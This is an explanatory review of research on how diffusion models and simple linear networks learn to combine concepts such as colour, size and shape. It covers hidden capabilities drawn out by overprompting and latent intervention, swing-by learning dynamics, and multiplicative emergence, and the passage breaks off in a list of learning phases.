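Park and colleagues repeated the circle experiment with background colour as a third concept, making eight combinations. They trained networks on one starting combination and the three that differ from it in a single concept, and tested them on the other four. Early in training, the images generated for a test combination were close to a class in the training data. The path through concept space then curved away from that class, as it had on the two-dimensional map.

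This was a harder test because half the combinations were missing rather than a quarter. When size had the strongest signal, the networks were still not generating two of the four unseen combinations correctly after 80,000 steps. The paths for those two had turned sharply, however, and the researchers take this as a sign that the networks could already vary the background independently. That inference depends on the turn being a reliable marker of the ability, which is a strong assumption when the correct images never appeared.

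Changing the signal of one concept mostly affected how quickly the network learned that concept, but it also affected learning speed for the others, even though the concepts were independent in the data.

### Objects, relations and hierarchies

Because Park and colleagues made their own data, they knew that the training set contained no small blue circles, which familiar class was nearest, and how much each concept changed the pixels. They could also change one of these things without changing the others. With photographs of faces, they had to guess which concept had the stronger signal, because nobody can write down the process that generates faces. They acknowledge that their setup is simple and that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational.

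Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* Earlier studies mostly used single objects whose properties vary continuously, so the training data cover the possible combinations densely. This team built a harder test from scenes with several objects. One version paired ten sphere colours with ten cube colours, another paired colours with numbers of objects, and a third paired colours with the direction from one object to another. The models saw every individual colour, number and direction in training, but the researchers held out up to 80 of the 100 combinations.

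Accuracy on the unseen combinations fell as more of them were held out, even with 100,000 training images. The drop was smallest for colour pairs and largest for directions. Wrong colours tended to be similar to the right one, and wrong counts were usually off by one, which suggests that the models had partly learned these concepts. Wrong directions, however, were scattered around the circle. A map of concept space would probably show hidden progress on colour and number, but might show little on direction.

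Jeong and colleagues also found that the loss curve can fail to show when a model is losing a skill, as well as when it is gaining one. When they trained some models on 10,000 images to draw a given number of spheres, accuracy rose early and then fell, while the training loss decreased smoothly.

A list of properties is not enough to describe a picture of two objects. The words "red, blue, square, circle, above" do not specify which object is red or which is on top. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained models on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The models first learned to include the right colours, then to include the right shapes, then to match colours to shapes, and finally to position the objects correctly.

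Concept signal does not obviously predict this order. Moving an object changes at least as many pixels as recolouring it, yet the model learned position last. Wang and colleagues found that the stages came closer together when a language network already trained on text encoded the prompts, so the timing depends on how the prompt is encoded as well as on the images. Park and colleagues cite an example of a similar order across model sizes. As an earlier image generator got larger, it learned to draw an astronaut, then a horse, and then the astronaut riding the horse.

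Hierarchies cause a different problem because a high-level choice restricts which smaller features can appear, so the concepts can't vary independently along separate axes. A graph that links each concept to those it depends on represents them better. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on artificial data in which small features combine into larger ones according to fixed rules. The models needed more data to learn the higher-level rules than the lower-level ones. With a moderate amount of data, they produced samples that made sense in small patches but not as a whole. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the same progression over time, with models learning deeper rules as training continues.

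## Drawing out an ability before ordinary prompts can

Park and colleagues suspected that their networks could already draw small blue circles at the time of the sharp turn, when ordinary prompts still produced red ones. They took checkpoints from five training runs and tried two unusual ways of getting each one to draw small blue circles. Both worked earlier in training than ordinary prompts did, and also in runs where ordinary prompts kept failing.

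### Overprompting and latent intervention

In the researchers' example, the average blue circle in training has the colour (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and an ordinary prompt specifies that colour. Overprompting specifies a more extreme blue. The researchers tried five blue values (0.6, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95), lowering red and green to match, so the most extreme colour was (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). They reported the highest of the five accuracies. Because the first value is the ordinary prompt, overprompting can hardly score worse than ordinary prompting.

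Latent intervention leaves the prompt alone and changes the network's internal version of it. A small part of the network, the embedding module, turns the prompt into a longer list of numbers, *h*, which the rest of the network uses as it draws. The researchers replaced *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*b* − β*g*

Here *b* is the part of *h* that points in a "blue" direction, and *g* is the part that points in a "large" direction. The researchers found the blue direction by embedding the extreme blue (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and the large direction by embedding a large size. Setting α to 1 doubles the blue part, and setting β to 1 removes the large part. They tried 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 for α and 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for β, for a total of 16 combinations. The network's weights do not change.

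Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000, while ordinary prompts took until about step 8,000 in some runs and failed in the others.

The researchers also tried overprompting on the blue triangles, with half of the colour labels missing. Overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts were still failing in three of the five runs after 2,000. In those three runs, the missing labels had apparently kept ordinary prompts from drawing out the ability but had not stopped the network from learning it. They report this test only with half the labels missing, so it is unclear whether overprompting would work on a network that had never seen a colour label on a red triangle.

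From these results they hypothesize that generative models learn hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently during training, and that ordinary prompts may fail to bring them out. On this account, the network first becomes able to vary colour and size separately, and later learns to connect ordinary prompts to that ability.

### Is a more extreme blue the same request?

An overprompt describes a different picture from the ordinary prompt. The classifier only distinguishes red from blue, so it accepts a vivid blue circle even though the ordinary prompt describes a dull one. This still counts as a capability under the researchers' definition, which doesn't specify how the ability must be drawn out. Similarly, if a driver can get a car with loose steering round a corner by turning the wheel further than usual, the car is able to turn even though its steering needs work.

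Asking for something beyond the training range often makes a network less accurate. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion models to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models could still draw circles of 24 pixels, but they failed from 27 pixels up. When one requested value was out of range, the models mostly got the others right, which is consistent with an extreme blue leaving the circle's size intact. Accuracy on out-of-range sizes also depended on how the network encoded the numbers in the prompt. It was about 52% with a linear encoding and below 10% with two common alternatives. An overprompt could therefore fail because of the encoding, even if the model has the ability. The colour labels were categories, so the study did not test extreme colours.

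A bigger problem is that overprompting would work earlier than ordinary prompting even if control over colour developed gradually. The average red in the example is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), so the ordinary blue's red and blue values are each 0.1 away from the midpoint between the two colours. The strongest overprompt's values are each 0.45 away, 4.5 times as far. Suppose small circles come out red by default, and the colour in the prompt has to overcome this default. If the network responds in proportion to the prompt, the strongest overprompt needs only 22% of the colour control that an ordinary prompt needs.

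The timing suggests that colour control started late, though it does not show that the ability arrived all at once. Ordinary prompts began to work at step 8,000. If colour control had grown steadily from the first step, the strongest overprompt should have worked by about step 1,800, but it did not work until about step 6,000. Steady growth from around step 5,400 would fit both the 6,000 and 8,000 figures. This calculation is rough, since networks may not respond in proportion to inputs they have never seen.

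Reporting the best of several attempts also favours the unusual methods. Suppose each accuracy comes from 32 pictures and every setting succeeds half the time. The best of five settings would then score about 60% on average, and the best of 16 about 66%. This bias is far too small to turn failure into success in all five runs. The same sweep also failed on earlier checkpoints, so trying many settings does not produce small blue circles by itself. Choosing one of 16 settings gives the network little information about the answer, at most four bits, but the choice has to be made by somebody who can recognise a small blue circle.

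### Did the hidden ability arrive suddenly?

Park and colleagues claim that the hidden ability arrives suddenly, rather than growing slowly until it is strong enough to show. They contrast this with grokking, a delayed rise in accuracy on new examples, where researchers have found gradual progress inside the network.

The researchers' main evidence is that nothing they tried worked before the turn. Soon afterwards, both methods started working at about the same step in every run, although the runs started from different random weights. When the researchers varied the contrast between red and blue, the unusual methods also reached 50% accuracy near the turn. They think the change is a phase transition, and that the delay before ordinary prompts work can be arbitrarily long.

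They also tested classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make image generators follow their prompts more closely. At each step of removing noise, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Setting *w* to 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and larger values give the prompt more influence. If the word "blue" already had a weak effect on small circles before the turn, guidance should amplify it, and the sharp turn should soften or disappear. But the turn stayed sharp at every guidance strength the researchers tried, and guidance helped only after the turn. This is good evidence against the idea that colour control had existed all along in a weak form. It is less useful for judging how fast colour control grew once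 it started, because the researchers show the guided runs as paths through concept space, without a time axis.

The agreement between the two main methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the latent intervention gets its blue direction by embedding the most extreme overprompt. Both methods therefore push the network towards the same colour, and we would expect them to start working at similar times. Measuring accuracy can also make a gradual change look sudden, because a circle that shifts steadily from red through purple to blue is scored as wrong until the classifier labels it blue. A graph of how blue the circles became under one fixed overprompt would be more informative.

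The researchers also took the embedding module from the end of training and put it into earlier checkpoints. If the rest of the network could already use colour properly and the only remaining problem was reading the prompt, this transplant should make ordinary prompts work early. It did in some runs, at about the same time as the other two methods, but not in others. The failures are hard to interpret, because a run that never learned to follow the ordinary prompt has no good embedding module to transplant. The successes suggest that the drawing part of the network was ready first, but the transplanted module had thousands of extra steps of training, so the researchers were supplying part of the skill. Overprompting doesn't have this drawback, since it uses the checkpoint unchanged.

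### Women in hats and smiling women

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for features such as hats and smiles. They shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and trained the same kind of network for 2 million steps, which took about a day.

In one version, the training data had men with hats, men without hats and women without hats. Latent interventions began to produce women in hats at about step 500,000. Ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat never worked, even 1.5 million steps later, and by the end of training they mostly produced women without hats. Anyone relying on ordinary prompts would have concluded that the network could not combine the two features. In the successful runs with the circles, ordinary prompts worked perhaps 2,000 steps after the hidden ability appeared.

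The other version left out smiling women. Prompts for them first produced women who were not smiling, probably because gender changes more of the picture than a smile does. The path then turned, as it had with the circles, but it never fully reached the target. Pictures that gained more of one feature tended to lose some of the other. The researchers report no intervention for this case, so the idea that the model had a hidden ability to draw smiling women is a guess based on the turn.

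Some other networks can produce similar combinations from ordinary prompts. Farid and colleagues trained models on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile in CelebA. When prompted for unseen combinations, a diffusion model called DiT drew them correctly, including a blond man who was not smiling. MaskGIT, which builds an image by predicting codes from a fixed set, produced badly distorted faces for the same request. Adding a training objective improved MaskGIT's results, but it also changed how the network learns, so the improvement does not show whether the original network had a hidden ability. The DiT result shows that a long hidden phase is not inevitable with faces, and that part of the failure with hats may come from the particular network or the way it received its labels.

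### Searching for hidden combinations in other models

Park and colleagues also found that overprompting could improve unusual combinations in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a large public image generator, though they offer this only as a proof of concept. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) ran the most thorough independent test of the idea in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*. They trained small diffusion models on captioned pictures of two coloured shapes, one partly behind the other, with 54 possible combinations. They then compared ordinary prompts with steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal activity while it generates an image. One version adds the numbers to the prompt's embedding, and another adds them deeper in the network.

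When they removed one of the 54 combinations from the training data, ordinary prompts produced it reliably and did slightly better than steering. This was a much milder test than the circle experiment, which left out one combination in four. Sethi and colleagues found that the number of different combinations in training matters more than the total number of images, which may explain why no hidden phase appeared here.

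Steering worked better than ordinary prompts when the gaps in the training data were harder. In one experiment, the models saw squares behind other shapes but never in front of them. Ordinary prompts for a front square failed, but steering the prompt embedding succeeded more than half the time. In another, the shape at the back was blue whenever it was a circle and never otherwise. Steering could often separate the color from the shape, which ordinary prompts could not do. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models could combine concepts in ways that ordinary prompts did not elicit.

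Steering helped networks much less when they were trained on incomplete captions. If the captions specified fewer than two of the four properties, accuracy stayed below 30% even with steering, and the networks mostly got the unmentioned properties wrong. Overprompting worked on triangles, but half of the red triangles in that experiment kept their colour labels, whereas these captions never mentioned the missing property.

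The same team steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got better pictures of beakers. But when they steered it towards people walking left, many pictures barely changed and a few people turned to the right.

Steering also gives the network more help than overprompting does. The researchers ran an optimiser for 5,000 steps on pictures of the exact combination they wanted, to find a list of numbers to add to the prompt embedding. For a full caption, the list has 5,120 numbers. The network's weights stay frozen, so the network still has to produce the picture, but 5,120 numbers fitted to examples of the answer can carry far more information than a choice among 16 settings. These successes therefore lie somewhere between revealing an ability and supplying it.

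*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a similar weakness, because it needs a picture of the new combination to start from. Nobody gave the model one in the case of the small blue circles. The method adds noise to a picture of an unseen combination, such as a digit in a new colour. It then follows the pretrained model's predictions to high-probability images nearby, and blends the most relevant ones into a guide for making new pictures. On coloured digits and CelebA faces, this worked better than using only the starting picture or the closest class from training, so the model evidently contained useful pieces of the new combination.

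*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using no target pictures or further training. Its method works on larger generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which can draw a child on a swing but struggle with a carrot on a swing. The method spreads the embeddings of the prompt's words further apart, giving the unusual word more influence, and then moves them slightly towards the prompt's overall meaning. On a benchmark of rare requests, Stable Diffusion 3's score for objects with unusual properties rose from between 33 and 49 to between 85 and 90, depending on whether people or another AI model graded the pictures. Scores for relations between objects improved less, from around 50 to around 60.

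Kang and colleagues chose the strength of the change, a factor of 1.3, by trying several values on the same benchmark, so those scores are probably somewhat inflated. This tuning can't explain all of the improvement, because Stable Diffusion 3 also did better on a separate test of ordinary requests, where its score for giving each object the right attributes rose from 0.36 to 0.61. But this second result makes the title's claim harder to assess, because the change may simply make the model follow prompts better in general. The requests in the first benchmark were rare but not known to be absent from the training data, so the model may have been recalling a few examples instead of inventing a combination. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise argues that pretrained models have untapped potential for rare concepts. One of its examples is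 a running sunflower with legs, which a generator failed to draw even from a detailed description written by a language model.

Some failures look more like missing skills. Jeong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on scenes with known numbers of objects, but its counting remained unreliable. Further training gives a model more help than any of these interventions, but its failure doesn't rule out a hidden ability that another method could reveal.

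Researchers can't establish that a combination of concepts is new to a model unless they know what was in its training data, and for most large generators they don't. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) measured the internal activity of SDXL, a large generator whose training data is undisclosed, as it processed 24 concepts such as animals, foods and art styles. Activity was more similar for two concepts from the same category (average similarities of 0.41 to 0.47) than for two from different categories (0.27 to 0.33). Keeping an animal partly separate from an art style should make the two easier to recombine, but this measurement can't show that SDXL can draw anything that ordinary prompts fail to produce. Bradley found a similar separation in a model trained on a known set of photographs from Flickr. That model could draw a cow jumping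 over a candlestick from an ordinary prompt, even though the combination was absent from its training data.

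## A solvable model of why some concepts are learned first

Park and colleagues' equations for their circles included the wrong answer from the start, so the equations could not explain why the networks drew small red circles before small blue ones. Yang and colleagues looked for a cause by reducing the problem to one they could solve mathematically. Their network only has to copy points, but it still learns strong concepts before weak ones and slows down towards the end. With a second layer, its output can also move towards the right answer, then away from it, and then back.

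### From drawing circles to copying points

In the circle experiments, the prompt gives colour and size as numbers, and the classifier estimates the same numbers from the generated picture. If the generator and the classifier work perfectly, the two sets of numbers match. An earlier version of the work, *Dynamics of Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024), therefore leaves out the picture and trains a network to return its own input, which the researchers call the structured identity mapping task.

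The training points form clusters, one for each concept, and each cluster lies on its own axis. The test is a point that combines all the concepts. With two concepts, the parts correspond like this:

| Circle experiment | Copying task |
|---|---|
| Large red circles | An optional cluster at the origin |
| Large blue circles | A cluster some distance along the colour axis |
| Small red circles | A cluster some distance along the size axis |
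| Concept signal | The distance of the cluster from the origin, μ |
| Variety within a class | The spread of the cluster, σ |
| Small blue circles, never in training | The point with both distances at once |

In most of the experiments, each cluster had 5,000 points, and each point had 64 coordinates, nearly all of them unrelated to any concept. The researchers repeated one experiment after removing every training point close to the test point. They had to remove few points, and the results hardly changed, so the network was not simply copying a nearby example.

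### One layer: strong concepts first, and no detours

A one-layer linear network multiplies its input by a table of weights, *W*, and does nothing else. Training reduces the average squared difference between input and output. If the starting weights are small, the network's output on axis *k* for the unseen point is

output(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*aₖt*)) × μₖ, where *aₖ* = σₖ² + μₖ²/*s*

Here *t* is training time, in units that depend on the learning rate, and *s* is the number of clusters. The rate *aₖ* is the average squared value of the training data on that axis. An axis with larger values contributes more to the squared error, so training corrects it faster.

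Suppose colour has a signal of 1, size has a signal of 2, and both have a spread of 0.05. The network then learns colour at a rate of about 0.50 and size at a rate of about 2.00, so doubling a concept's signal makes learning about four times as fast. At time 0.80, the network has reached 80% of the right size but only 33% of the right colour. It reaches 80% of the right colour at time 3.2.

Variety in the data can reverse this order. If the spread on the colour axis rises from 0.05 to 2, the rate for colour becomes 4.5, and the network learns colour before size even though the size signal is still twice as strong.

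The formula also explains the slowdown. The remaining error on each axis shrinks by a constant fraction per unit of time, so progress is fastest at the beginning. Colour takes 3.2 units of time to reach 80%, and nearly 6 more to reach 99%. Someone who watched the output slow down well short of the target might think learning had stopped.

On a map of the two concepts, the output curves towards the cluster with the stronger signal, much as the image generators' paths did. But it can't make a real detour, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated in the training data, so what the network learns about size doesn't affect what it learns about colour. Apart from a small contribution from the starting weights, each output only rises towards its target, and the test error only falls. When Yang and colleagues trained deeper networks, the outputs of some did turn back, which the one-layer solution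 cannot explain.

### Two layers: an early success that reverses

The researchers then studied a network that computes *UU*ᵀ*x*. It applies one table of weights to the input *x*, then applies the same table, flipped, to the result. The product *W* = *UU*ᵀ is itself a single table, so a one-layer network can represent everything this network can. But the two learn differently, because training this network adjusts *U*, and every change to *U* affects several entries of *W* at once.

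With two concepts, three entries matter. The size entry *S* carries size from the input to the output, and the colour entry *C* does the same for colour. The cross-term *X* lets size leak into colour and colour into size. To copy correctly, the network needs *S* = 1, *C* = 1 and *X* = 0. If *a* is the rate for size and *b* the rate for colour, the entries change as follows:

- rate of change of *S* = 2*aS*(1 − *S*) − (*a* + *b*)*X*²
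- rate of change of *C* = 2*bC*(1 − *C*) − (*a* + *b*)*X*²
- rate of change of *X* = *X* × [(*a* + *b*) − ½(3*a* + *b*)*S* − ½(3*b* + *a*)*C*]

At first all three entries are tiny, so the products of entries hardly matter and each entry grows exponentially. With the same signals and spreads as before, the growth rates are 4.0 for *S*, 2.5 for *X* and 1.0 for *C*. The network therefore builds up a leak between size and colour faster than it learns colour.

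The size entry *S* soon passes about 0.77, which turns the bracket in the third equation negative, and the cross-term begins to shrink. The colour entry keeps growing slowly and takes over as the leak disappears. With more concepts, the cycle can repeat, with each newly learned concept suppressing its own cross-terms before the next concept grows.

Whether this produces a visible reversal depends on the starting weights. Suppose *S* and *C* start at 0.01 and *X* at 0.008. For the unseen point, the colour output is *C* + 2*X*, because the size signal is 2, and it should equal 1. Following the equations forward in time gives these values:

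| Time | *S* | *C* | *X* | Colour output | Squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.027 | 0.089 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.000 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The test error falls, rises a little and then falls again. The colour output climbs to about a fifth of its target, then drops by a third before starting its main rise.

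Most of the early colour output comes from an error that happens to lower the test error. At time 1.5, the leak supplies 0.18 of the colour output of 0.21. It adds the same 0.18 to the output for small red circles, which should have no blue in them, so the network is making everything small slightly blue. In the test, this partly makes up for the network having barely learned to copy blue. Training includes small red circles, so it removes the leak, and the test error rises because the network still copies too little blue. The training error falls the whole time.

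Yang and colleagues first called this pattern transient memorization, because the output turns back towards a cluster from training, and later renamed it swing-by dynamics. It resembles double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again. But double descent usually involves a network fitting the quirks of individual training examples, whereas here the network gets the average behaviour of the data wrong.

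The early improvement requires cross-terms that start positive. A negative cross-term pushes the colour output away from blue from the start. Random starting weights make each sign equally likely, and with only a few dimensions, most of the relevant cross-terms are positive fairly often. In higher dimensions, cross-terms also tend to start much smaller than the entries for the concepts themselves. This fits the experiments, where the reversal was strongest in deep networks with few dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the error fell more slowly for a while but did not rise.

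The researchers also produced runs with three and four concepts in which the error fell three or four separate times. They had to choose the signal strengths carefully and search for suitable random seeds, so these runs show that repeated reversals are possible but not that they are common.

### The check in image generators

To see whether the error behaves this way in a real generator, Yang and colleagues returned to diffusion models and coloured circles. The large circles filled 70% of the image's width and the small ones 30%, and they varied the contrast between red and blue. As before, the path bent first towards the concept with the stronger signal. This time they also measured the squared distance between the generator's position on the concept map and the small blue corner. That distance fell, rose and fell again, and movement across the map slowed at a roughly exponential rate.

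The bend is weak evidence for the two-layer theory, since the one-layer solution bends too. The rise in error is better evidence, because error should not rise in a one-layer network that starts from small weights. It is still unclear whether leaking cross-terms caused the rise, because the researchers averaged the positions over five runs with different random seeds. If the sign of each leak were random, the effects should partly cancel in the average. Something more consistent might push a diffusion model towards the right answer early on, and nobody measured its equivalent of the cross-terms.

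### When one concept blocks another

The square of the cross-term in the colour equation can stop the network from learning colour. It reduces *C* whatever the sign of the leak, so a large leak can shrink the colour entry before it can grow. Yang and colleagues show a run with three concepts, with signals of 0.7, 1.7 and 3, in which training pushed the weakest concept's entry to zero almost immediately and it never recovered. The network ended up combining two of the three concepts, and its test error levelled off above zero.

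In the two-concept example, this happens if the cross-term starts at 0.01 instead of 0.008, which makes all three entries equal. The network then treats "small" and "blue" as a single property, and training with these equations can never separate them. The network ends up copying size and ignoring colour.

However, 0.01 is the largest cross-term that the other two entries allow. With any smaller cross-term, some independent trace of colour remains, so the leak eventually fades and the colour entry starts to grow again, though this may take a very long time. In the idealised equations, permanent failure therefore requires an exact coincidence in the starting weights. The failed run with three concepts may have been an extremely long delay, which someone looking only at the end of a training run could not distinguish from permanent failure.

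### Where the idea comes from

The two-layer model belongs to research on deep linear networks, which stack several tables of weights with nothing nonlinear between them. Researchers study these networks because they learn in complicated ways but are simple enough to analyse. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, broke the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns and found the full learning curve for each. If *u* is how much of a pattern the network has learned and *c* is the pattern's strength in the data, then *u* grows at a rate proportional to *u*(*c* − *u*). Learning is slow when *u* is near zero, fast in the middle and slow again near the end, and the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/*c*.

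The size and colour entries follow the same kind of curve when the cross-term is negligible. Depending on where it starts, the curve can look like a gradual climb or a long plateau followed by a jump. The rise from 10% to 90% takes the same time whatever the starting value, but a smaller start means a longer wait beforehand. This rise takes up 65% of the time needed to reach 90% from a start of 0.01, and 27% from a start of one in a million.

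In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) applied these solutions to how children learn categories. One of their networks learned the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It distinguished animals from plants before it distinguished birds from fish, because the first distinction accounts for more of the data. For part of its training, it predicted that salmon can fly.

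Simple arithmetic explains this error if the network learns one pattern at a time. One of the four items can fly, so the network first gives every item a score of 0.25 for flying. After it learns to separate animals from plants, both animals get 0.5. When it learns to separate birds from fish, the canary's score goes to 1 and the salmon's to 0. Saxe and colleagues proved that a one-layer network never makes this kind of temporary mistake in their setting. The inputs there are uncorrelated and equally strong, so the network learns all the patterns at about the same time. In the copying task the inputs differ in strength, so even a one-layer network learns size before colour.

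The salmon's detour occurs even though each pattern develops independently. The prediction goes up and down because the patterns are learned at different times and push it in opposite directions. The earlier solutions assumed starting weights that kept the patterns separate. Yang and colleagues found the cross-terms by dropping that assumption.

Similar stages can occur outside linear networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses a broader family that includes convolutional networks and a simplified form of the attention used in transformers. During each plateau, a network behaves like a smaller one that has learned all it can. The plateau ends when the network begins to use one more unit, such as a neuron or an attention head. In linear networks, the stages occur because some patterns in the data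 are stronger than others, whereas in the simplified attention model they occur because the units have different starting weights. The paper fully analyses learning over time only for some simple two-layer networks, and the same architectures can learn smoothly from other starting weights.

### What the copying task leaves out

Because the network is linear, its output for small blue is exactly the sum of its outputs for small red and large blue. Once it copies both training clusters correctly, it must also copy the combination. The theory can explain how long a network takes to combine concepts and the route it follows, but it assumes that learning the parts is enough. An image generator could perfectly draw every kind of circle it was trained on and still fail on the new combination.

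The model also lacks the kind of hidden ability that Park and colleagues reported. The copying network has no separate component for reading prompts, so it has no equivalent of being able to draw a small blue circle but misinterpreting the request. One could imitate overprompting by giving the network a larger colour value. At time 0.80, when the one-layer network produces 33% of the right colour, tripling the colour input would bring the output close to its target. But a linear network responds in proportion to its input at every stage of training, so this method never suddenly starts working.

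Explaining latent interventions would require a theory of what happens inside the network. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) is a step toward one. It studies when a network starts to represent a concept as a consistent direction in its internal activity. The paper compares how the activity changes from a red circle to a red square with how it changes from a blue circle to a blue square. If the two changes point the same way, a direction for "square" found using red shapes also works for blue ones.

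In their exact solution, the agreement between the two directions can rise above its final level and then fall back, and smaller starting weights make the peak higher. Small image networks showed the same relationship between starting weights and peak agreement. An intervention might therefore transfer between colours better in the middle of training than at the end. However, the solution assumes that the output layer is always perfectly adjusted to the rest of the network. The training data also contained all four combinations of shape and colour, so the solution does not cover a network that has to produce a combination it has never seen.

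## Why skills made of several parts appear late and suddenly

Yang and colleagues' copying network could combine concepts as soon as it had learned each of them, because its output was a simple sum. But many skills fail if any one part is wrong. A drawing of a small blue triangle is wrong if the triangle is red, even if its size and shape are right. Some researchers think this helps explain why complicated skills appear late and abruptly.

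### Concept distance

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. They arranged the eight possible classes as the corners of a cube, which they call a concept graph, with an edge between any two classes that differ in only one property. The concept distance between two classes is the number of properties that differ, so a large red circle and a small blue triangle are three apart.

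The training data covered the large red circle and its three neighbours: the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle. Three of the four missing classes are one step from the nearest training class, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, is two steps away. The researchers graded each drawing with separate classifiers for shape, colour and size, then multiplied the probabilities that each property was correct.

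The network learned the classes in order of distance. It got shapes and sizes roughly right by about the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but nearly everything was red until the tenth. Blue appeared in the classes one step away around epoch 20, and in the small blue triangle only around epoch 40. The order also held when the researchers added background colour as a fourth property. It held less well on the CelebA photographs, where the network learned one unseen combination of gender, smile and hair colour before the training classes.

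A weaker concept signal for colour could explain why colour came last. Okawa and colleagues point out that most of the training images were red, but most were also large and most were circles, so this imbalance can't be the reason.

### Multiplying the parts

The researchers also offer a toy model of the delay. Suppose a skill needs *n* parts. At each training step the network has a chance *p* of learning any part it still lacks, and it never forgets one. The chance that it still lacks a given part after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)ᵗ, so the chance that it has learned the part is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ. If the parts are independent, the chance that it has all of them is

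(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01, this gives:

| Step | One part | Five parts | Twenty parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 | under 0.001 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The formula explains lateness well. A one-part skill has an even chance of being in place by step 69, and a five-part skill by step 204. The delay grows slowly after that, with each further doubling of the number of parts adding just under 70 steps.

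It explains suddenness less well. The chance of having a one-part skill takes about 219 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, while a five-part skill takes about 286. The five-part rise is slower, but it looks quick compared with the longer flat stretch before it. The formula describes an average over many training runs. In any one run, the whole skill arrives in a single step, when its last part does, but only because the model assumes that each part arrives in a single step.

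The average wait for the whole skill depends heavily on the assumption that the parts are independent. With five independent parts, the wait is about 228 steps. If one change in the network supplied all five parts together, the average would be 100 steps. If the network could start learning each part only after it had learned the one before, the average would be 500 steps.

The assumption also fits the experiment badly. A network that can draw large blue triangles, small blue circles and small red triangles has shown control over shape, colour and size. If each of these skills, once learned, worked in every combination, the network should have been able to draw small blue triangles immediately, but it took roughly another 20 epochs. Control over colour apparently did not carry over fully from the easier combinations, so the network still had to learn something about combining the parts.

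In the experiment, the network got shape and size mostly right long before colour, so the jump in the score didn't come from several parts improving together. When two of three factors are close to 1, the product of all three is close to the third. Multiplication therefore explains why the score stayed low until the network learned colour, but not why colour improved so quickly at the end.

### Which score is the misleading one?

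Okawa and colleagues also scored the small blue triangle by adding the credit for each property instead of multiplying it. This score rose smoothly, and they call it deceptive. Schaeffer and colleagues had made nearly the opposite complaint about language models, that giving credit only for completely correct answers makes steady improvement look like a jump.

Suppose a network asked for a small blue triangle always draws a small red one. It gets the size and shape right but the color wrong, so averaging the three scores gives 0.67 and multiplying them gives zero. Zero is the right score for anyone who needs a blue triangle, but the average is a better guide to whether training is making progress.

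The average is also an unreliable guide to progress. A network that got each property right two thirds of the time, independently, would also average 0.67, but it would already draw the correct picture 30% of the time. The network that always draws red might be about to learn blue or might never learn it. Plotting each property separately, as Park and colleagues did, would distinguish these cases. But that requires knowing what the parts are, which is easy for coloured shapes and much harder for a skill like writing a legal argument.

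### A made-up language with two kinds of rule

Lubana and colleagues think the term "emergence" should apply only when three conditions are met. Performance on a task must improve nonlinearly, several tasks must improve this way at the same time, and the improvement must coincide with the network learning some structure in the data that those tasks depend on. A steep curve on one test would not be enough, nor would a jump produced by one badly chosen metric. Checking the third condition requires measuring the structure separately from the tasks, which is one reason the researchers invented a language.

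The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided among ten classes that have no entities or properties in common. A grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech. Type constraints determine which words can go together, much as a person can walk but a telephone cannot. Relative constraints govern which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and descriptive constraints govern which descriptions fit an entity. The researchers trained a small transformer to write sentences freely, unscramble jumbled ones, and write sentences containing given words. It saw new sentences at every step, so it could not do well by memorizing whole sentences.

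Learning went through three phases:

- **Grammar.** At about step 100, the network began to write grammatical sentences. It also began to put more individual words in the right place when unscrambling.
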